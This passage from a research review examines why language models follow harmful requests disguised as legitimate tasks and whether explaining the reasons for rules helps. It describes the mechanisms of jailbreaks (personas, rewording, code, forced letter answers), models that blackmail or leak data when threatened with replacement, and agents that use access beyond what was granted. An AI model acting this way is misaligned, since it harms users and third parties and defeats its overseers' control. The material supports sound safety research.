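These results fit the behavioural evidence that models can judge a request correctly and then not act on it. They don't show that this is what happens when the task changes, because none of the four studies compared a direct request with the same request inside a legitimate-looking task.

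### Different disguises, different failures

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B when three kinds of disguised request succeeded. Giving the model a different persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording a request to change its apparent meaning suppressed the harm signal. Hiding a request in code suppressed both, so the signals were almost the same as for a harmless request.

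The harm signal returned while the models were writing their answers, strongly for the personas and reworded requests and more weakly for the code. The refusal signal also returned, but Chua and colleagues think it came too late to change the answer. These measurements have a limit, because the refusal signal for the reworded requests was high before the answer began and the models complied anyway.

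Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests, which cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level. This is causal evidence that the training helps, but it doesn't prove that linking the signals was responsible, because the training also included examples of explicit refusals.

When a stranger asks the model to correct a patient's record, the two signals could distinguish several kinds of failure. The table assumes that the model refuses a direct request for the data but discloses it when asked to make the correction.

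| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | The model doesn't register the harm in a correction request |
| Strong | Weak | The model registers the harm, but the task description fails to trigger refusal |
| Strong | Strong | Refusal begins to form, but the task outweighs it |

If the harm signal were strong and the refusal signal weak, two of the three explanations would still be possible. The model may have learned an exception for corrections, or its refusals may depend on how a request looks, even though it represents the harm well.

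None of these studies tested requests to correct a record, satisfy an audit or document a case. The twelve models Otroshi Shahreza tested are all open, so researchers could take the readings on his prompts. But a harmfulness direction built from requests about weapons or hate might not detect the harm in those prompts, because an insurance number is harmless when the model gives it to its owner. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk. A better direction might come from the test with registered representatives, where the same claim is proper or improper depending on the record.

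### A hazardous question as an exam item

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of what happens inside a model when the task changes. The study used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, with each also asked as an open question without the options. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen3 8B about 1%, but neither refused more than a tiny share of the multiple-choice versions. Both models chose the right option about as often for questions they had refused in open form as for the rest.

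Llama's internal activity differed too. For open questions that it usually refused, the similarity to the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Epifantsev and colleagues also used a tool that estimates the model's next word at each layer. With open questions, the first word of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the probability of that word stayed near zero, while the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18.

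These readings are correlational, so the researchers also tested causation by disabling the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of a refusal's first word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore interferes with refusing in Llama, but the effect is small, and refusal did not return in Qwen3 8B. The heads are also in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can't have weakened the refusal signal at layer 11.

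Changing the prompt had a much larger effect, and restricting the answer mattered more than describing the task. On questions Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its reply would begin with the first word of a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt included answer options but no instruction about the format of the answer. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice, without restricting the reply, left it at 0.34 to 0.52.

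Tool calls and forms also fix the format of an answer. In the product-offer test, the model had to return structured fields, which may have contributed to the leaks independently of the compliance note. Forms are only partly comparable to multiple-choice questions, because a form often allows a blank, while an instruction to write one letter leaves no room for a refusal. A single letter may also help a dangerous user less than a full answer. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness signal, so the models may still have represented the hazard internally in the multiple-choice versions.

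### Tracing an answer back to words in the prompt

A reframed request might succeed because the model gives too much weight to a few reassuring words. Layer-wise relevance propagation can help test this by estimating how much each word of the prompt contributed to an answer. It starts from the model's score for a particular output, such as the first word of a refusal, and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer. In the simplest version, input *i* receives

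*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the input's value, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit *j* in the next layer, and *R*ⱼ is the share of the score already assigned to that unit. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to attention layers, where activations multiply one another and this simple rule is not enough.

If reassuring words lead the model to break the rule, "audit" or "correction" should account for a large share of the score for complying, and the mention of protected data should contribute little to the score for refusing. But a large share for "audit" wouldn't show whether the model reacts to compliance vocabulary or has learned an exception for audits.

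The shares also depend on the method's rules, and some versions can produce different shares for two networks that compute exactly the same function. The shares can therefore suggest which words to test, but causal evidence requires changing those words and running the model again. Campbell and colleagues made that kind of change when they removed mentions of authorisation from students' prompts, but they did not measure the models' internal activity.

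### Denying the harm or admitting it

Reasoning traces contain more detail than a harm or refusal signal, but as with the agents that broke workplace rules, a stated reason may not be the real cause. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces from four open reasoning models. In every trace, the model at least partly complied with a harmful request. Four of the 16 labels are especially relevant here.

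| What the sentence does | Number of sentences | Share of all sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the need to refuse but overrides it | 296 | 0.52 |
| Argues that the request is permissible | 660 | 1.16 |
| Assumes an innocent motive to justify helping | 780 | 1.37 |
| Adds a warning while still helping | 678 | 1.19 |

In some sentences, the model overrides a need to refuse that it has already recognised, which fits the explanation that the task outweighs the rule. In others, it argues that the request is permissible, for example because it is educational, or assumes an innocent motive. Both fit the explanation that the model has found an exception, and together they were almost five times as common as overrides. However, a few long traces could contribute many of these sentences, so the ratio doesn't show how many failures each explanation accounts for.

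In 70% of the traces that produced harmful content, the five sentences before that content began neither justified helping nor mentioned a risk, a rule or a safer alternative. This is consistent with a model that doesn't treat the request as forbidden. But the five-sentence window excludes arguments made earlier in the trace, and many of these models comply with openly harmful requests, so some may never have had a working rule.

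Kakkar and colleagues left out traces that ended safely, so their study can't show that any kind of sentence causes compliance. A model may argue that a request is permissible just as often before refusing it as before complying with it. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Eight people labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using examples from their work. When a label applies to only one sentence in a hundred, even a small error rate can change the count considerably.

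Probes of the models' activations could not replace these labels. The best probes scored above 0.85, where 1 is perfect, at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but only 0.46 to 0.50 at distinguishing all 16 labels. It is therefore still difficult to tell an argued exception from an admitted violation, even with access to the model's internals.

### Secrets that affect unrelated writing

Models can also reveal information when nobody has asked for it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

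The second copy was right 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No story contained the secret word. When the word was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument made of amber-coloured wood. GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance, so its secrets also affected the stories, but they led the second copy to pick the wrong word more often than the right one.

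The secret word still leaked, in a different way, when models were given a stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with it. Most models then wrote stories so far from the word that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. Opus's score fell to 25%, so reversing every guess would have been right 75% of the time. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at high speed. The instruction did make it much harder for the guesser to name the exact word without options to choose from.

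Holtzman and West chose the secrets and compared the resulting stories, so their experiment shows that the secrets affected the stories, but not how this happened inside the model. They suggest that writing a story requires many small choices, which a word already in the prompt can influence. Short jokes, which leave fewer choices, leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

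A model may therefore disclose some secrets without judging whether a rule applies. In these cases, it isn't answering a request for the secret, and the task gives it no reason to reveal it. Holtzman and West illustrate the risk with a financial assistant that must not mention its company's shortage of capital, but then writes an unrelated report full of phrases about running out of money. A similar influence could contribute to the indirect disclosures in PDC-Bench, where models described a person's job without naming it. This influence can't explain the correction failures, in which Apertus gave a stranger another person's complete insurance number.

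## Whether teaching the reasons for rules closes the gap

If models have learned what forbidden requests look like, teaching them what the rules are for should help when the same content comes up in an unfamiliar task. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried versions of this, with mostly encouraging results. But none of the studies below measured a framing gap before and after training. Most tested whether good behaviour carried over to situations unlike the training examples, which is only indirect evidence about reframed requests.

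### Teaching a model its policy

In ordinary safety training, people or a judge model use a written policy to decide which answers are good. The model in training never reads the policy and must infer it from the scored answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the policy directly. The company used this method for o1 and its other reasoning models of the time.

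OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. It put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, had the model answer safety-related requests, and kept only the examples whose answers applied the policy well. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on those requests, reasoning traces and answers, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy rewarded better answers.

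The resulting o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Greater caution alone would have made it refuse more of the harmless prompts. However, o1 also differed from those models in general ability and in reasoning before it answered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

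A policy's text may also leave out its reasons, and knowing the text isn't always enough to follow the policy. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, models often mentioned the confidentiality rule but didn't treat a correction as a disclosure.

### The case for explaining rules

Anthropic puts more weight on explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating judgment that it can apply case by case. Anthropic generally favours judgment and tries to explain the rules it does set. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to write the rules itself.

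Unexplained rules may generalise badly. If developers train a model to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user, the model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. This could affect its behaviour in unrelated conversations.

That is a prediction about training. The legal scholar Yuval Shany points out in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution provides little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. Two May 2026 reports on Anthropic's alignment blog provide some of that context and include experiments.

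### Rules with and without reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage called midtraining, in which a model reads many synthetic documents about its rules before it trains on example conversations. In a toy demonstration, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a preference for American things. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the cheese examples were the same, the explanations must have caused the difference.

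The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the documents in this work had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that it wasn't enough for the two to appear together.

Li and colleagues then compared three rulebooks built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. They trained two Qwen models on equal amounts of material from each. In the test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data.

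Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Model | Rules only (%) | Rules and subrules (%) | Rules and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 2 | 0 |

This is the best available comparison of teaching reasons with teaching an equal length of extra rules. Models taught the reasons seem to invent fewer exceptions, which is one explanation for why they break rules. But the exceptions were counted from what the models wrote, which may not be why they acted. The test also covers only one kind of misconduct and doesn't include forbidden requests presented as legitimate tasks.

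In another comparison, midtraining followed by example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Example conversations with reasoning traces, modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, cut it only to 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3. With enough examples, though, training on the traces worked nearly as well on Qwen3, so part of midtraining's advantage may be that it needs less data.

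### Putting the reasons in the examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar situations and never took the harmful option. They then generated new responses to such situations, using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training.

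| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (million tokens) | Harmful actions in the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Examples of declining the harmful option | 30 | 15 |
| Examples that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

The behaviour was acceptable in all of these examples, so something else in the answers must explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, which is plausible. But the best set of extra instructions also told the assistant to follow established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have expressed stronger commitments as well as better reasons.

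The advice examples are more relevant to unfamiliar framings, because they look nothing like the tests. A user might ask what to do when breaking a norm would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the assistant itself has to act. As the last step in preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so training the model on ethical dilemmas achieved little unless the answers were good.

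Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A tester who looked only at blackmail would have overestimated how much the training improved the model's behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that more varied training data helped without any added reasons. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful requests used chat without tools. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but added tools the model didn't need and more varied system prompts, some describing situations where helping was supposedly acceptable. Behaviour in the fictional tests then improved faster during training. This fits the earlier finding that refusals learned in conversation carry over only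 partly to settings with tools. It also suggests that developers could reduce the framing gap by training on more framings, though the researchers didn't measure that.

### When the lesson doesn't carry over

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that what models learn from documents can be fragile. Its models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

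Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model still knew the charter and endorsed it about equally. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test. The ship experiment shows that this correlation doesn't always hold, so a tester can't rely on a model's account of its principles to predict how it will act.

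Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them.

These results are stronger evidence against relying on documents than against teaching reasons. The charter's rules include arbitrary details, such as a limit of three runs a week, that nobody could derive from a general idea of fairness. But someone who knows that a confidentiality rule protects patients' privacy can work out that correcting a patient's number for a stranger breaks it. The 2% result is still a concern because, if it applies to privacy, a few training examples that reward a helpful correction of someone else's record could undo the effect of a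 great deal of explanation.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports another negative result. The company trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 230,000 documents depicting well-behaved AI systems, and another copy on documents depicting badly behaved ones. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two copies had similar scores on most realistic chat tests and similar average scores on the agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. One likely reason for the difference is that their reinforcement learning targeted harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also differed in that they were about fictional AI systems and did not teach the model its own rules.

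Explanations may not be the only way to get broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. They report gains that extended beyond the subjects used in training and lasted under adversarial pressure.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same confidentiality rule, one with the reasons for it and the other with subrules of equal length. Neither copy would see a correction request or an audit in training. If reasons help with unfamiliar framings, the copy that learned them should have a smaller framing gap on both types of request. The test should also include requests from people with a genuine right to the data, to check that a smaller gap isn't the result of refusing everyone.

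### Finding the legitimate need in a request

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, use reframing to make models more helpful. Their method has the model look for a legitimate need behind a sensitive request and serve that need safely. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the original request.
2. It rewrites the request, assuming the user means well, to keep the need for information and remove the harmful content.
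3. It uses the rewritten request to improve its first answer.
4. The researchers train the model to give the improved answer to the original request, using only answers that a judge model found more helpful than the first attempt.

The rewriting follows written guidelines that draw on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone, and on Joel Feinberg's requirement that any restriction be the mildest one that works. The model therefore works from reasons, but the final training examples contain only requests and answers.

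The researchers tested seven open models on prompts from two safety collections. After training, the Qwen, Llama and Phi models became more helpful, but the two Mistral models did not. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, and the judge preferred its new answer in 89.7% of comparisons and its old one in 9.1%. Training this model on its own rewritten answers worked better than training it on those of a much larger model, which gave a win rate of 83.4%.

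The gains in helpfulness had little effect on safety. The judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rated the new answers as safe as the old ones in nearly all comparisons for nearly all models. Llama Guard 3 separately judged 91.5% to 100% of the answers safe, depending on the model. Gemma had also selected the training examples, which could have biased its scores in favour of the new answers, but two other judge models agreed with its results. Gemma matched the majority of human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of safety comparisons, in a sample of only 50.

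Rewriting helped most with explicitly harmful prompts. When the models used the method without any training, the judge preferred the new answer to these prompts in 63.4% of cases and the old one in 21.4%. For harmless prompts, the two were even. The original models had usually refused the harmful prompts outright, so any safe and relevant information was an improvement.

The philosophical guidelines contributed little. With the full method, Qwen3.5 27B's new answers won 68.9% of comparisons on one collection. They won 66.9% without the guidelines, but only 20.9% without the step that rewrites the answer. Rewriting the answer was also the most important step in preparing Anthropic's advice examples. In both cases, having a good answer to imitate seems to have mattered more than the rest of the procedure. However, Claude consulted the constitution while rewriting, so the reasons may have shaped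 those answers.

Manoranjan and colleagues also compared their method with training on written safety reasoning, which often produced bare refusals. They suggest that such reasoning deals mainly with whether to answer and too little with how. Their method did better on four of the seven models.

SHARD addresses over-refusal more than the framing gap, since its prompts mostly look harmful from the start. The model still refused requests with no legitimate need behind them, such as one for a nurse's home address. If asked to correct another patient's record, a model trained this way might explain how that patient can get the error fixed. But the training also teaches it to assume that users mean well, which might make it more likely to supply the number. The researchers didn't test requests of this kind.

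### Rules that no reason can override

If a model weighs purposes, dishonest users can try to mislead it with false explanations. In the logs that Talos examined, a model dropped its objection to a bulk-email project as soon as the user offered an innocent explanation. Li and colleagues found that learning the reasons for rules made models less likely to excuse their own misconduct, but no user in that test offered a false excuse, so it didn't measure whether the models would accept one.

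Askell and colleagues think fixed rules make the most sense when mistakes are very costly, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would reward manipulation. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic reserves what it calls hard constraints for especially high-stakes behaviour. Claude should keep to them even if it "has somehow been convinced that ethics requires otherwise". The same applies to its duty not to undermine human oversight. The constitution gives reasons for these rules too, but Claude is not supposed to reconsider them whenever it hears a good argument. For most other decisions, it should use its judgment.

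OpenAI similarly distinguishes its hard rules from its defaults. For example, a user who asks for an insulting comic "roast" can generally override the default against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

An operator's ban on sharing patients' records falls between these cases. Disclosures are irreversible and false excuses are easy to invent, which favours a fixed rule, but an absolute ban would also block authorised representatives. The operator could instead specify in advance what counts as evidence of authorisation, such as the field that named each patient's representative in Otroshi Shahreza's tests, so that a story about an audit or a deadline would not affect who is entitled to the data.

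Even a fixed rule depends on the model recognising when it applies. Apertus 70B still disclosed most records after the rule expressly forbade corrections, and some models leaked customers' data under the strictest policy in the product-offer test. Understanding the reasons for privacy could therefore help a model recognise that a correction is a disclosure, while a fixed rule would stop it from accepting an excuse to disclose data.

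### Proper tasks done with too much access

Agents pose a further problem because they can do a legitimate task in an improper way. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that most safety tests miss this because they record only whether a model refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones. If one agent tidies a folder with a tool that can access only that folder, and another uses a tool that can access the whole account, both get full marks for complying with a harmless request.

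Li and Zhao propose three separate measures for an action *a*:

- **Competence:** *a* does what the user intended.
- **Restraint:** auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the authority the action uses is within the authority *A* that the user granted.
- **Resistance:** *a* doesn't carry out a malicious request or an instruction planted by an outsider.

An action is safe only if it meets all three conditions. In the product-offer test, a model that wrote a good offer but included the customer's income would pass on competence but fail on restraint. It would still pass the test if scoring were based only on refusal and compliance.

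In research that Li and Zhao cite, agents used only the access they needed in under 15% of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. One reason is that a narrow tool often requires details such as which folder to use, while a broad tool requires few or none. They also cite a model that was trained to reject planted instructions but deleted user accounts in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as routine, such as part of a software test. The same model without that training refused. Training the model on how attacks look had apparently made it worse at recognising an attack that looked different.

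They go too far in concluding that developers can't train this kind of safety into a model. Their reason is that the limits of the user's permission don't appear in anything the model reads, but in Unfinished-Bench, the agents read documents that contained the limits. Some models respected nearly all of these limits, while others broke at least half, and training could account for some of the difference. The argument is stronger where nobody has told the model what it may do.

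The model need not be the only safeguard, whatever training achieves. Li and Zhao want a separate program to check each action before it takes effect, then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. For personal data, the program would compare a message's purpose and destination with what the operator permits, and a user's cover story would not affect the result. Someone still has to specify those permissions, which is difficult for open-ended tasks. A program that searches for exact values would also miss indirect descriptions like those in PDC-Bench. Withholding data that the task doesn't need avoids both difficulties. If the hospital portal in Otroshi Shahreza's tests had supplied only the logged-in patient's record, no correction request could have extracted anyone else's.
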